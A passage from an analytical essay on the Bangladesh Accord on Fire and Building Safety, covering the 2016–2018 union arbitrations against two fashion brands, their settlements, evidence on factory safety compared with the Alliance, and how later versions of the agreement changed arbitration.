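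The unions chose Hans Petter Graver, a Norwegian professor, as their arbitrator in both cases. Both brands chose Graham Dunning. In December 2016 the parties agreed that one tribunal would hear both cases, which removed the risk that two tribunals would interpret the same articles differently. Donald Francis Donovan, an American, became the presiding arbitrator in February 2017, nearly seven months after the first notice.

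The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) asked for an initial deposit of €150,000 for each case, half from each side, so the unions had to find €150,000 for the two cases before arguments began. Levine and Ambast report that the arbitrators worked at discounted hourly rates. The unions' lawyers, from the firm Covington & Burling, charged them nothing, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). This free representation matters for anyone hoping to bring similar cases, because these required expert reports, a long dispute over documents and eight procedural orders, all without reaching a hearing.

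These are the main dates, from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) and the tribunal's orders:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2016 | The unions start the first case (PCA Case No. 2016-36) |
| 11 October 2016 | The unions start the second case (PCA Case No. 2016-37) |
| 3 February 2017 | The tribunal is complete |
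| 23 May 2017 | The tribunal tells the parties that it will hear the claims |
| 16 June 2017 | The unions file their full statement of claim |
| 4 September 2017 | The tribunal gives its reasons for hearing the claims, and rules on confidentiality |
| 29 September 2017 | The brands file a joint defence |
| 15 December 2017 | The unions and the first brand report a settlement |
| 18 January 2018 | The unions and the second brand report a settlement |
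| March 2018 | Date set for the hearing, which never took place |
| 26 June 2018 | The parties report that both brands have done what they agreed to do |
| 17 July 2018 | The tribunal terminates both cases |

Levine and Ambast give later dates for the settlements, but the press release and the termination order agree on the ones above.

### A tied committee

The Steering Committee had neither upheld nor rejected the unions' charges. In the first case, it reported only that it "does not agree on the merits of this case". In the second, the three union members found merit in the charge and the three company members found none. In both cases, the committee told the parties that the unions could go to arbitration.

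The brands disagreed, arguing that Article 5 called for a majority vote, so a tie was not a decision and left nothing to appeal. They also said that a decision had to be a document analyzing the arguments and evidence in detail, which the committee's short letters plainly were not. This was an objection to admissibility, so if it succeeded, the tribunal would dismiss the claims without considering whether they were true.

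The tribunal rejected the objection in May 2017 and gave its reasons in September, in an order that the Permanent Court of Arbitration published with redactions. The ruling was unanimous, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win*.

The tribunal rejected the complaint about the committee's paperwork. Article 5 did not specify what a decision had to contain, and the tribunal refused to add requirements that the signatories had not agreed to. The 21-day limit also suggested that nobody had expected a long written judgment. The committee had investigated and discussed each charge and put the outcome in writing. The tribunal considered this a decision, even though the committee had not settled the merits.

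The tie was harder, because the words "majority vote" supported the brands' position. The tribunal asked what the unions could have done next if the brands were right. They could have filed the same petition again with the committee that had already considered it. Or one of the union members could have "crossed the floor" and voted to reject the unions' own charge, giving the unions a four-to-two decision against them that they could appeal. In a passage that Desierto quotes, the tribunal said the signatories could not have intended "that kind of gamesmanship". Nor could they have meant to allow arbitration to a claimant who lost the vote outright while refusing it to one who had persuaded half the committee.

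That last point seems decisive. The brands' reading followed the words of Article 5 closely, but it gave a party with a stronger claim fewer rights than one with a weaker claim.

If the brands had won, the tribunal would have dismissed both claims as premature and the unions would have had to return to the committee. The effect on later disputes would have been more serious. Companies held half the committee's votes, so by voting together they could have kept any claim against a brand from reaching the arbitrators. The right to arbitration, which looked unconditional in 2013, would have depended on whether the ILO's chair was willing to break ties. The unions could have responded with the tactical vote that the tribunal described, but the brands would presumably have objected that a vote cast against the voter's own opinion was not a real decision either.

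The objection delayed the unions less than it might have. In April 2017, while the tribunal was still considering whether to hear the case, it ordered the parties to prepare their main arguments. The unions were therefore able to file their statement of claim about three weeks after learning that the objection had failed.

The tribunal never had to choose between Dutch law, which the unions preferred, and Bangladeshi law, which the brands preferred. It found that the preliminary questions would have the same outcome under either. It left the choice to be argued along with the merits, and the cases settled before it decided.

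### What the public could know

While the parties argued about confidentiality, the tribunal ordered them to keep everything secret, including the existence of the cases. The unions wanted the PCA to publish nearly everything on its website, including the brands' names, the written arguments, the transcripts and any award, and to withhold only confidential business information. They said the Accord was close to a public document and its many signatories and workers had an interest in how a tribunal interpreted it. As a compromise, they suggested publishing only basic information on the website and letting the other signatories, unions and witnesses to the Accord read the documents.

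The brands wanted complete secrecy, except that they were willing to publish a redacted award at the end so that other signatories could learn what the Accord meant. According to Levine and Ambast, they argued that confidentiality was standard practice in commercial arbitration and that Dutch and Bangladeshi law both implied a duty to keep it. They added that the Accord reported on factories without revealing which brands bought from them. They also argued that the "mere disclosure of the existence of the arbitrations" could irreparably damage a brand's reputation, even if the brand turned out to have done nothing wrong.

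The tribunal did not think either side's examples from other arbitrations settled whether to keep the cases confidential. The Accord cases were unlike arbitrations against a state or ordinary commercial or labour disputes. More than 200 companies had signed the Accord, which covered over 1,600 factories and more than two million workers, and governments and the ILO had been involved in negotiating and overseeing it. The tribunal concluded that there was a "genuine public interest in the Accord" and refused to order complete secrecy.

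The tribunal still kept the brands' names confidential. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017) explains that the Accord recognised a need to protect the brands' business information and reputations. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because Article 19 of the Accord protects purchase volumes and "information linking specific companies to specific factories", and saying that a brand faced a claim would not by itself have linked it to any factory. The tribunal was more convincing when it relied on how the committee had applied the Accord, since the brands could show that its disclosure guidelines kept the performance of individual companies confidential.

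The parties then worked out the details in a protocol, which the tribunal adopted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2017). Hearings would be private. The PCA would publish the tribunal's orders and any award, but each side first had 21 days to propose redactions, and the tribunal would settle disagreements about them. The protocol protected anything that would let a reader infer who the brands were, so the published orders omit the brands' home countries, their lawyers, the dates of the committee's meetings and the number of factories in dispute.

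The protocol allowed a party to disclose confidential material if the law or a stock exchange required it, or if this was necessary to enforce an award. A brand that lost and refused to pay would therefore have risked being publicly named in court, although the unions would have had to take reasonable steps to preserve confidentiality there. That risk gave the brands a reason to comply beyond the court's power to compel them.

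Secrecy also weakened the unions because much of the pressure on companies to join the Accord had come from the fear of bad publicity, and an unnamed brand faced little of it. The ruling cast suspicion on the other signatories too, since the PCA had announced that two global fashion brands were accused of neglecting factory safety, and they could have been any of the 200 or so companies that had signed.

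### Hundreds of factories in one case

The case involved a very large number of factory buildings, and a separate trial over each one's fire doors and columns would have taken years. The unions proposed to avoid this by dividing the case into two phases.

In the first phase, the tribunal would decide whether each brand had broken the Accord and what kinds of payment it owed, and then set a single sum for each brand to put into escrow. For repairs, the unions suggested estimating the average cost per factory from a random sample of perhaps 20% of the brand's suppliers. The tribunal would then multiply that average by the number of factories the brand was liable for. With an average of $40,000 and 100 factories, for example, the brand would pay $4 million.

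Hazard pay had its own formula, which multiplied the number of workers at a factory by the number of days the factory was late and by a daily rate. The unions proposed a rate of at least 30% of normal pay. To support it, they had to rely partly on examples from outside the contract, which were hazard payments made by the UN and the US government. They also cited the Accord's articles on workers' pay during repairs and their right to refuse unsafe work.

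The sums could have been very large. Suppose a factory employed 1,000 people at $4 a day and finished its repairs 300 days late. Hazard pay at 30% would be $1.20 a day for each worker, or $360,000 for the factory over the whole delay. For 100 such factories it would be $36 million, nine times the cost of repairs in the first example. These figures are invented, and hazard pay was probably the harder claim to win, but a brand's lawyers would surely have made the same calculation with real figures.

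Under the plan for the second phase, factories could apply for money from the escrow account to finish their repairs, and individual workers could apply for hazard pay. The tribunal would settle any disputes about the account. Factories and workers would have been able to receive money through an arbitration that they could not have started themselves.

The brands called the proposal "inefficient and impractical" because the parties would have to argue about sums for kinds of payment that the tribunal might not allow. The brands were also still carrying out their duties under the Accord, so the number of unfinished repairs would keep changing during the proceedings. They wanted the tribunal to decide first whether there had been a breach, which remedies were available and on what principles. They suggested that the parties might then be able to settle the amounts themselves.

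The unions admitted that they did not have enough information to carry out the sampling. Their expert had estimated repair costs for the factories, but the published order omits the figures.

In September 2017 the tribunal took a middle course, telling both sides to argue about how to calculate compensation, including the two formulas and the 30% rate, but not to collect any data. It postponed setting a sum for the escrow account and deciding how factories and workers might claim. This was sensible, but it meant that a union victory at the March hearing would have brought no money straight away. The unions would still have faced an argument about amounts and then a claims process, for repairs that were in many cases already overdue when the arbitrations began.

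### The fight over documents

The unions could follow a factory's repairs in the Accord's public reports, but they needed a brand's contracts and the names of its suppliers to prove that the brand's terms made those repairs unaffordable.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2017) records that the unions asked for documents covering every factory the brands had listed under the Accord, including factories they had since dropped. The unions said that only the brands knew the names of all these suppliers and the terms agreed with them. The brands replied that the requests were too broad and too expensive to answer. They also argued that the requests reversed the burden of proof, because the unions had accused them over certain factories and were now asking them to prove that they had not broken the Accord at any factory.

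The brands, for their part, complained about unequal access to documents. The two union federations sat on the Steering Committee and so held papers about how it had interpreted the Accord. The brands said the unions had used some of these papers in their case while the brands could not see the rest.

The tribunal largely accepted the unions' view of which factories and years were relevant for document exchange, without deciding whether that view was right for the case as a whole. To limit the burden of two especially broad requests, it let the unions choose ten additional factories. Both sides had until 21 November 2017 to hand over the documents it had ordered.

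Two days after that deadline, the unions and the first brand suspended their case to negotiate. The second brand's case continued. That brand promised to finish handing over documents by the end of November, and disagreed with the unions about how long each side should have to write its final submission. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 7* (2017) settled that disagreement and moved the start of the hearing from 12 March to 17 March. The unions filed their reply, with new evidence and expert reports, on 9 January 2018. The second brand signed a settlement eight days later, according to Covington (2018).

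The brands may have settled because the documents were damaging, but the timing also fits other explanations. Parties often settle shortly before a hearing, when their largest legal bills are still ahead and each side has seen the other's arguments. The unions also had reasons to compromise, including the uncertain claim for hazard pay and the long wait for money even if they won.

### The settlements

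Little is publicly known about the first settlement. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017) states that the brand's supplier factories would complete their repairs and that "substantial funds" would be available for the work. The parties have not published the sum.

They published more about the second settlement. The brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL (2018). The other $300,000 went to a fund that IndustriALL and UNI had set up to support their own work on pay and conditions. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *International brand to pay $2.3 million to fix safety hazards* (2018) puts the number of factories at more than 200. The law firm LALIVE, in *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), uses that figure for the two settlements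 together, which may explain the difference.

The $2 million payment averages about $13,000 for each of the 150 factories. The published orders do not state how much work remained, so it is unclear whether that was generous. The brand may have had mostly small repairs left, or it may have paid much less than the remaining work would have cost. The payment was significant compared with the Accord's fees, which were at most $2.5 million per brand over five years.

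The settlement partly resembled the unions' escrow plan. The brand paid a lump sum, which the Accord's organisation distributed to eligible factories. The published terms do not include hazard pay, so the workers who had spent years in the unrepaired buildings apparently received nothing directly.

The parties also had to make sure that the brands would pay, so they left the arbitrations suspended. Each brand had conditions to meet by 30 April 2018, and from 15 May either side could restart the case by giving notice. If a brand had failed to pay, the unions could have gone back to the same three arbitrators with their evidence already filed. Under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, the parties could instead have asked the tribunal to record each settlement as an award, which the unions could then have enforced in court. They may have preferred suspension because it kept the terms out of a document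 that the PCA would have had to publish in some form.

Neither side needed to restart the proceedings. On 26 June the two brands and the unions told the tribunal that the brands had met their obligations, and the tribunal closed the cases three weeks later. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), the unions and the brand in the first case split the costs of the tribunal and the PCA equally.

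### Whether the unions were vindicated

Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI, said the cases "prove the Accord's power to hold companies accountable". The unions' closing statement also treats the breaches as established. It says the brands did not require factories to fix hazards in time and left thousands of workers in danger. The Maquila Solidarity Network goes further, writing that the settlement "confirmed" the second brand's failure.

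No tribunal ruled that either brand had broken the Accord. Both brands had denied breaking it, and neither has publicly admitted doing so. A company may pay $2.3 million to settle because it expects to lose, or because a hearing and the risk of a larger award would cost more, even if it expects to win.

The nearest thing to a finding comes from two members of the Steering Committee, one from a company and one from a union, who investigated the second brand. They agreed that it had no "systematic or holistic management system" for dealing with the Accord and managing repairs until early 2016, when the Accord was almost three years old. This carries some weight because the company side's representative accepted it, and the lack of a system makes missed deadlines easier to believe. But the Accord did not require a brand to have such a system, and the two members could not agree on whether the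 charge had merit.

Hoffman's statement is easier to defend than the ones about breach. The unions used a contract to bring two multinational companies before a tribunal. The companies tried and failed to have the claims thrown out, and then they paid. DW's *Unions hail deal to pay out for garment worker safety* (2018) quotes her as saying that more than 150 factories could finally make repairs "that were needed years ago". The settlement probably got money to those factories sooner than a victory would have, because the tribunal had planned further stages. Even so, almost two years passed between the first notice and the final payment, and the unions had free lawyers.

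The settlements did much less to clarify what the Accord required. The published orders establish that a tied committee cannot block a claim, but they do not resolve whether a series of stern letters to a supplier satisfies Article 12, how a tribunal would judge prices under Article 22, or whether workers could ever receive hazard pay. An award would not have bound later tribunals, but it would have given them and the other signatories a reasoned answer to start from. The unions gave that up in exchange for the repairs, an understandable choice for a union whose members work in the buildings.

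The effect on other companies is uncertain. Levine and Ambast conclude that the cases did not deter the industry, because more than 180 brands signed the 2018 version of the Accord within its first months. The signatures only partly support that conclusion, since many of those brands were already members and would have drawn attention by leaving. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* reports that the settlement led lawyers for brands to warn their clients about liability. Both accounts could be right, since a brand could stay in the Accord and also start checking whether its suppliers had made structural repairs.

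## Did the Accord make factories safer, and did enforceability cause it?

By April 2018, a month before the Accord's first five years ended, its engineers had inspected 1,620 factories and found 134,489 hazards, an average of 83 per factory. Roughly half were electrical (68,102), a third were fire hazards (45,271), and the other 21,116 were structural. Dunning takes these numbers from the Accord's own quarterly report, which reported average repair progress of 84%.

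There is fairly good evidence that factories became safer. It is much harder to show that the arbitration clause contributed, because the rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety had no such clause and reported similar results.

### Repairs reported and repairs checked

The 84% includes repairs that factories had reported as finished but the Accord's engineers had not yet checked. The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body that took over the inspections in 2020, now publishes figures with and without such repairs, which gives an idea of how much they can matter. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories as of 30 June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81% of the hazards. Adding the repairs that were ready for checking raises the figure to 88%, a difference of about 11,000 repairs. At the end of September,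 the International Accord still put average progress at 81%, in factories employing 2.8 million people.

The percentage of hazards fixed also counts a cheap repair the same as an expensive one. By November 2017, 94.8% of factories had removed lockable exits, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. Removing them costs little and could save hundreds of lives in a fire, while strengthening a column is slow and expensive. *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017), a research brief from New York University's Stern School of Business, found that structural repairs lagged well behind electrical and fire repairs. A factory could therefore report 80% progress and still have the kind of structural problem that brought down Rana Plaza.

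In February 2017, repairs were also behind schedule at 94% of the Accord factories with finalised repair plans (1,348 of 1,437). According to NYU Stern, the reasons the two programmes gave included a lack of money, unmotivated owners, and difficulty buying genuine fire doors, alarms and sprinkler parts. By November 2017, only 120 factories had finished every repair from their first inspection, although 665 had finished at least 90%.

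The 94% figure counts against the view that the threat of arbitration made brands keep to the timetable. Article 12 called for repairs on a mandatory schedule, and nearly every signatory brand must have been buying from factories that had missed it, yet the unions brought claims against only two brands. Late repairs alone therefore could not have been why those two were chosen, and the other brands had little reason to expect a claim merely because their suppliers were late.

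Factories have kept finishing their repairs since then, but slowly. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Safety Remediation Progress* (2023) counts 515 factories that had completed all their initial repairs by April 2023, ten years after the collapse. The council's *Monthly Report June 2025* (2025) counts 646, about a third of the factories it covered. The 2023 page also gives 91% progress on initial repairs. The lower 2026 figure probably doesn't reflect a decline, because the current agreement's Steering Committee changed how progress is calculated from January 2026.

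In the 2026 data, inspectors found 60,413 of the hazards during follow-up visits. Some of these may have been there all along, and others probably appeared later, as factories moved machines or stacked boxes in front of exits. A single round of inspections and repairs would have missed more than a third of the known hazards.

### Deaths and accidents

*Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) reports that more than 500 garment workers died in fires and building collapses in Bangladesh between 2005 and 2012, or about 60 a year, before the far greater losses of 2013. *The Nation* reports about 20 deaths across the whole industry in 2017, and says major accidents (more than five deaths or ten injuries) fell from about 17 in 2013 to between two and five a year. The labour activist Kalpona Akter told the magazine that she considers this the Accord's signature achievement.

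The timing complicates that view. Barrett and colleagues show that the number of significant accidents had already fallen to five or fewer in 2014, when the Accord was still carrying out its first inspections and factories had finished few of the big repairs. Quick fixes may explain part of the early fall. ISHN's *Bangladesh blowback hopes for improved garment factory safety*, a safety magazine article, describes factories removing locked gates after the first 300 inspections in early 2014. Owners may also have become more careful after Rana Plaza regardless of inspections, and 2013 may have been an unusually bad year.

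These totals cover the whole industry, so they can't show whether factories under the Accord became safer than the rest. Individual accidents do show some of what the Accord left out. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory that Accord engineers had inspected. IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh* says that Multifabs had finished all its fire and structural repairs except the sprinklers, and had separated the boiler room from the rest of the building to keep fire from spreading. But the Accord did not inspect boilers, which were the government's responsibility. The explosion killed at least 13 workers, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Factory boiler explosion shows need to expand Accord inspections* (2017). If The Nation's total is right, this accident caused most of the industry's deaths that year.

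The programme now covers boilers, and the results suggest that Multifabs was not an isolated case. By June 2026, the RMG Sustainability Council had inspected 3,128 boilers and found defects that threatened safe operation in 641, about one in five. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to about half of these, and the rest were out of use, temporarily or permanently.

Other deaths happened at workplaces outside the programme. A fire in October 2025 at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people. The International Accord's *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims* (2025) states that, to the organisation's knowledge, no signatory brand had listed either business as a supplier. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Textile Mill Fire in Bangladesh Signals Need for Expanded Safety Inspections* (2021) criticised a similar gap in coverage for the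 mills that supply cloth to garment factories.

Some factory accidents have little to do with the buildings. In September 2026, gas cylinders exploded in the grounds of Pretty Composite Textiles, near Dhaka, killing at least nine people (Singsit, 2026, *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh*). EFE's early report, *Al menos seis muertos en una fábrica textil de Bangladés* (2026), placed five of the first six victims inside vans and the sixth in a nearby shop, where stronger factory columns would not have helped them.

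The share of the industry that remained outside both programmes depends on the estimate of total factories and on whether one counts factories or workers. In March 2017, 2,256 factories were carrying out repairs under the Accord and the Alliance combined. NYU Stern estimated that Bangladesh had about 7,100 export factories, which would put less than a third of them in the two programmes. Other researchers put the total between 4,000 and 5,000. The covered factories were larger than average, and by NYU Stern's figures they employed 63% of the workers.

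### What the Alliance achieved without arbitration

The Alliance offers the best available comparison, because it began in the same summer, in the same country, and shared the Accord's inspection standards.

The early figures below come from NYU Stern. The Accord's 2018 repair rate comes from Dunning, and the Alliance's comes from The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse* gives the number of factories the Accord had dropped by 2018, and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) gives the Alliance's number.

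| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories carrying out or finished with repairs, March 2017 | 1,580 | 676 |
| Hazards fixed, early 2017 | 75%, including repairs not yet checked | 75.2% |
| Factories behind schedule, early 2017 | 94% | 35% |
| Factories finished with their first repair plan, early 2017 | 58 | 72 |
| Factories dropped, early 2017 | 60 | 145 |
| Hazards fixed, 2018 | 84% in April, including repairs not yet checked | 93% in November |
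| Factories dropped, 2018 | 109 by April | 178 by the end of the year |

On these figures, the Alliance did at least as well as the Accord on every measure of repair, and much better at meeting deadlines. PBS reports that about half of the Alliance's 666 factories had finished their repairs by April 2018. If arbitration were the main cause of progress, we would expect the Accord to have done better than the Alliance.

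The Alliance may not have been the better programme. Its factories were larger, averaging about 1,800 workers against roughly 1,300 for the Accord's, and a bigger factory can probably borrow more easily and spread the cost of a sprinkler system over more orders. Each programme also reported its own results, and NYU Stern warns that it did not adjust for differences in how they collected their data. Setting later deadlines also reduces the number of late factories without making any building safer.

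The Alliance also dropped a larger share of its factories than the Accord did. By the end of 2018 it had dropped 178, more than one for every four that remained, while the Accord had dropped 109, or about one for every fifteen. Dropping a factory with few repairs raises a programme's average without making any building safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the dropped factories had fixed 40% of their hazards. Adding them back would lower the Alliance's rate from 93% to about 82% and the Accord's from 84% to about 81%, removing nearly all of the Alliance's lead. The true figure may differ from 40%, but the Alliance's average would fall further than the Accord's at any plausible value.

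The workers in those factories were probably in the most danger. NYU Stern points out that a brand that stops buying from a factory loses its power to demand repairs there. The Accord's lower average may therefore partly reflect a decision to keep working on bad buildings, as its drafters intended, though one could also call that decision reluctance to punish stalling owners.

A more basic problem is that the two programmes shared some factories. Barrett and colleagues mention Babylon Garments, which had recently finished its repairs and supplied three Accord brands (H&M, Inditex and Tesco) as well as Walmart, an Alliance member. If H&M required a new staircase at a shared factory, the repair could count towards the Alliance's progress too. Any effect of the Accord's arbitration clause would then raise both programmes' results, and comparing them would hide it.

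The Alliance might also have been less demanding, or might not have existed, if its founders had not needed to respond to the Accord. So its record shows that factories could make most of their repairs for buyers who faced no threat of arbitration themselves, but not what would have happened if no brand had faced that threat.

### Inspections, orders and publicity

A third group of factories gives some idea of how much inspection can do without strong pressure from buyers. After Rana Plaza, the government's National Initiative took responsibility for export factories that neither private programme covered, about 1,650 by 2018. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, it finished its first inspections in December 2015 and planned to turn to repairs next. Barrett and colleagues found in 2018 that the government was still moving very slowly on safety.

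The owners of factories in the government's programme knew what was wrong with their buildings, but no group of large foreign buyers was threatening to leave together if nothing changed. This suggests that the threat of losing orders caused much of the safety improvement in the two private programmes. The comparison is rough, because the factories in the government's programme were probably also poorer and had worse access to loans.

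Repeated checking must have helped as well. The Accord's engineers had made 25,656 follow-up inspections by April 2018, about 16 for every factory, and the Accord had published 1,545 inspection reports with their repair plans. An owner who promised to install a fire door could expect someone to check that it was there. The Alliance also published its progress and named the factories it had suspended, so comparing the programmes cannot separate the effects of publicity from those of inspections.

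Arbitration's clearest contribution was the second brand's settlement, which paid for repairs at more than 150 factories, nearly a tenth of those under the Accord. To credit arbitration with anything else, one would have to show that other brands did more because they feared a claim. Any such effect would most likely appear while the two cases were under way. Between February 2017 and April 2018, the Accord's repair rate rose by nine percentage points, or about 0.6 a month. The Alliance's rose by about 0.9 a month between April 2017 and November 2018. These figures show no sign that the Accord sped up relative to the Alliance. But this is a weak test, because the tribunal kept the cases secret until September 2017, and few brands could have reacted to them before then.

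Campaigners are more confident. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe* calls the Accord's enforceability "key" and credits the programme with a drastic fall in deaths and injuries. A Bangladeshi manufacturer writing in FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza* credits regulation, pressure from buyers, public scrutiny and enforceable mechanisms. His account fits the evidence better, although he has an interest in presenting the industry as reformed and does not say how much each factor mattered.

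Arbitration may also have kept brands committed after the public lost interest in Rana Plaza, an effect that repair rates would not reveal. A union could bring a claim against an Accord brand that stopped requiring repairs. If that kept some brands from giving up in the third or fourth year, the arbitration clause helped sustain the inspections and the threat of lost orders. This is probably the most plausible case for the clause, but the Alliance's exit fees gave its members a reason to stay too.

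### Who paid for the repairs

NYU Stern estimates that repairs cost an average of $250,000 to $350,000 per factory. If that average held across the Accord's 1,620 factories, the total would be roughly $400 million to $570 million. Most of the bills went to factory owners, who complained that the same brands that demanded repairs also kept pushing prices down.

Suppose a factory needs $300,000 of repairs and sews three million shirts a year. Spread over five years, the repairs cost two cents a shirt. If buyers cut the price they pay by three cents a shirt over the same period, the factory has to pay for all the repairs from its own profits, with less revenue. A brand could insist on every repair in the plan, and appear to be fully committed to the agreement, while its price cuts made the repairs harder to afford.

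Barrett and colleagues write that brands came to Bangladesh for its very low prices and then pushed them lower, leaving little money for safety. According to the ISHN article, buyers offer less per garment every year. Neither source gives prices over time, so they don't show how far prices fell after 2013 or whether Accord brands behaved differently from others. The complaint is still plausible, because both programmes named lack of funding as a cause of delay.

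Article 22 of the Accord required brands to negotiate terms that made repairs financially feasible. In a statement quoted by Textile Focus, the labour groups that witnessed the agreement describe this as an obligation to pay suppliers enough to support safe workplaces. NYU Stern, however, says that neither programme firmly obliged brands to fund repairs. The labour groups' description is closer to the text, since Article 22 does impose a duty. But factories could not enforce that duty and no tribunal ruled on it, so NYU Stern may be closer to what happened in practice.

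Some factories got help. In a testimonial on the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*, one supplier says that the Accord paid 75% of the cost of its fire detection and protection system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The International Accord presumably chose a favorable testimonial. But IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord will continue until government is ready to take over* quotes even Siddiqur Rahman, then president of the garment manufacturers' association, as saying that progress would have been difficult without the Accord's support, though he added that owners had gone through "a lot of pain".

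Barrett and colleagues describe an industry splitting in two as a result. Factories that could afford the repairs kept their Western customers, while many others could not or would not pay, and their workers remained at risk. They estimate that fixing the remaining dangerous conditions, including those at subcontractors, would cost $1.2 billion, and propose that brands, factory owners, governments, development banks and charities share the cost.

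## How have later agreements changed the arbitration model?

The first Accord was due to end in May 2018, before most of its factories had finished their repairs. The brands and unions have replaced it three times. They filled most of the gaps in the arbitration clause, and the unions wrote new rules to make cases faster and cheaper. But the Accord lost control of its inspections in Bangladesh, and no union appears to have started another arbitration.

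### Four versions of the agreement

The signatory counts below come from the International Accord, IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* and the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Agreement reached on new 6-year International Health and Safety Accord*.

| Agreement | In force | Companies that signed | Terms on arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Accord | May 2013 to May 2018 | 220 by July 2015 | No seat, administering body or governing law; no mediation stage; no list of remedies |
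| 2018 Accord | May 2018 to August 2021 | More than 190 | Seat in The Hague; cases administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) |
| 2021 International Accord | September 2021 to October 2023 | 77 at the start, 199 by October 2023 | UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules by default; Dutch law; an optional faster procedure |
| 2023 International Accord, with separate agreements for Bangladesh and Pakistan | Since November 2023 | 54 at the start, 300 by September 2026 | UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules and the unions' labour rules of 2021 both among its governance documents |

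The legal seat of arbitration was probably the most useful addition. The brands and unions chose The Hague as the seat in the Bangladesh Accord (2018), so the unions could turn to the Dutch courts if a brand refused to cooperate. Dunning and Tompkins write in *Private Enforcement of Public Good* that the version in force in 2022 also expressly chose Dutch law. This settled which law applied, an issue the two sides had argued over in the 2016 cases and the tribunal had never decided.

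The 2018 version also expanded some of the brands' other promises. According to the lawyers Dzida, Staes Polet and colleagues, in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and Landmark Arbitration Rulings*, it required suppliers that closed or moved a factory for safety reasons to pay the workers severance. It also expressly protected freedom of association, the right to form and join unions. The suppliers still did not sign, so the unions presumably had to enforce these terms through the brands.

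Since November 2023, the International Accord has been a framework contract with an addendum for each country. A brand must join at least one country's programme. If it joins only the Bangladesh programme, it makes no detailed promises about its suppliers in Pakistan, and the unions would have trouble bringing a claim over a factory there.

Under the 2021 agreement, the Steering Committee still heard disputes first, and The Fashion Law reports that the committee would follow the 2013 timetable until it adopted a new one. According to the International Accord's *Governance*, the committee now has 15 members, with equal numbers from companies and unions and a neutral chair from the ILO. It could therefore tie again if the chair declined to vote. The unions could then cite the 2017 ruling that a tie does not block a claim, although a new tribunal would not have to follow it.

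### How the Accord lost its inspectors

The arbitration clause kept disputes between brands and unions out of Bangladesh's courts, but it could not protect the Accord's engineers, who worked in Bangladesh and needed the government's permission to stay.

Factory owners had reasons to want the Accord to end. They paid most of the repair bills but had no seats on the Steering Committee, and an owner who fell out with the Accord risked losing orders from all its member brands at once. Dunning and Tompkins note that the government also opposed an extension. The High Court then issued a restraining order against the Accord. By mid-November 2018, the Accord expected to close its operation in Bangladesh at the end of the month unless the government let it continue, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire & Building safety to cease operations in country*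 (2018).

The Accord avoided closure by negotiating with factory owners. In May 2019 its Steering Committee signed a memorandum with the Bangladeshi garment manufacturers' association to create the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners run the council together.

The handover was partly voluntary, because the 2018 Accord had already committed the brands and unions to pass the programme to a national body. But the court order must have weakened their position in the negotiations over when that would happen and how much power the factory owners would have. The Accord had depended on inspectors who were free from the influence of the companies they inspected, and the owners now had a say in the organisation that employed the inspectors.

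### What the unions could still enforce

The council's arrival raised a new problem for the unions because the 2018 Accord was about to expire. Without a new contract, the brands could have supported the council's inspections without any contractual obligation to the unions. In 2021 the global unions withdrew from the council to press for a new agreement, which they secured in late August, days before the 2018 Accord expired. Campaigners had wanted a successor that kept the brands legally liable, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety*.

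The new agreement separated the council's work from the brands' duties. The council inspects factories, follows up repairs, trains safety committees, handles workers' complaints and publishes the results. The brands' duties stay in their contract with the unions. The International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* confirms that these duties include providing terms that make repairs financially feasible. A union can therefore still bring a claim against a brand, but apparently not against the council for a careless inspection.

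This matters because a brand's duty to require repairs has always depended on what the inspector found. Suppose the council's engineers find overloaded columns in a factory and give the owner six months to strengthen them. If the owner misses the deadline and the brand keeps ordering without doing anything about it, the unions have much the same claim as before. If the engineers instead allow three years, perhaps because the owners' representatives on the council want more lenient deadlines, the brand can wait that long without breaching the agreement, and workers are less safe even though the arbitration clause is as strong as it was in 2018.

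That is a risk in the design, not evidence that the council has been lenient. The council now inspects boilers too, and its complaints service began covering issues beyond health and safety in November 2025, according to the International Accord. A council that includes local owners may also find it easier to keep working in Bangladesh than a foreign programme did. But the unions were willing to leave the council to get a binding contract with the brands, which suggests they did not think its inspections were enough.

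### Rules for unequal parties

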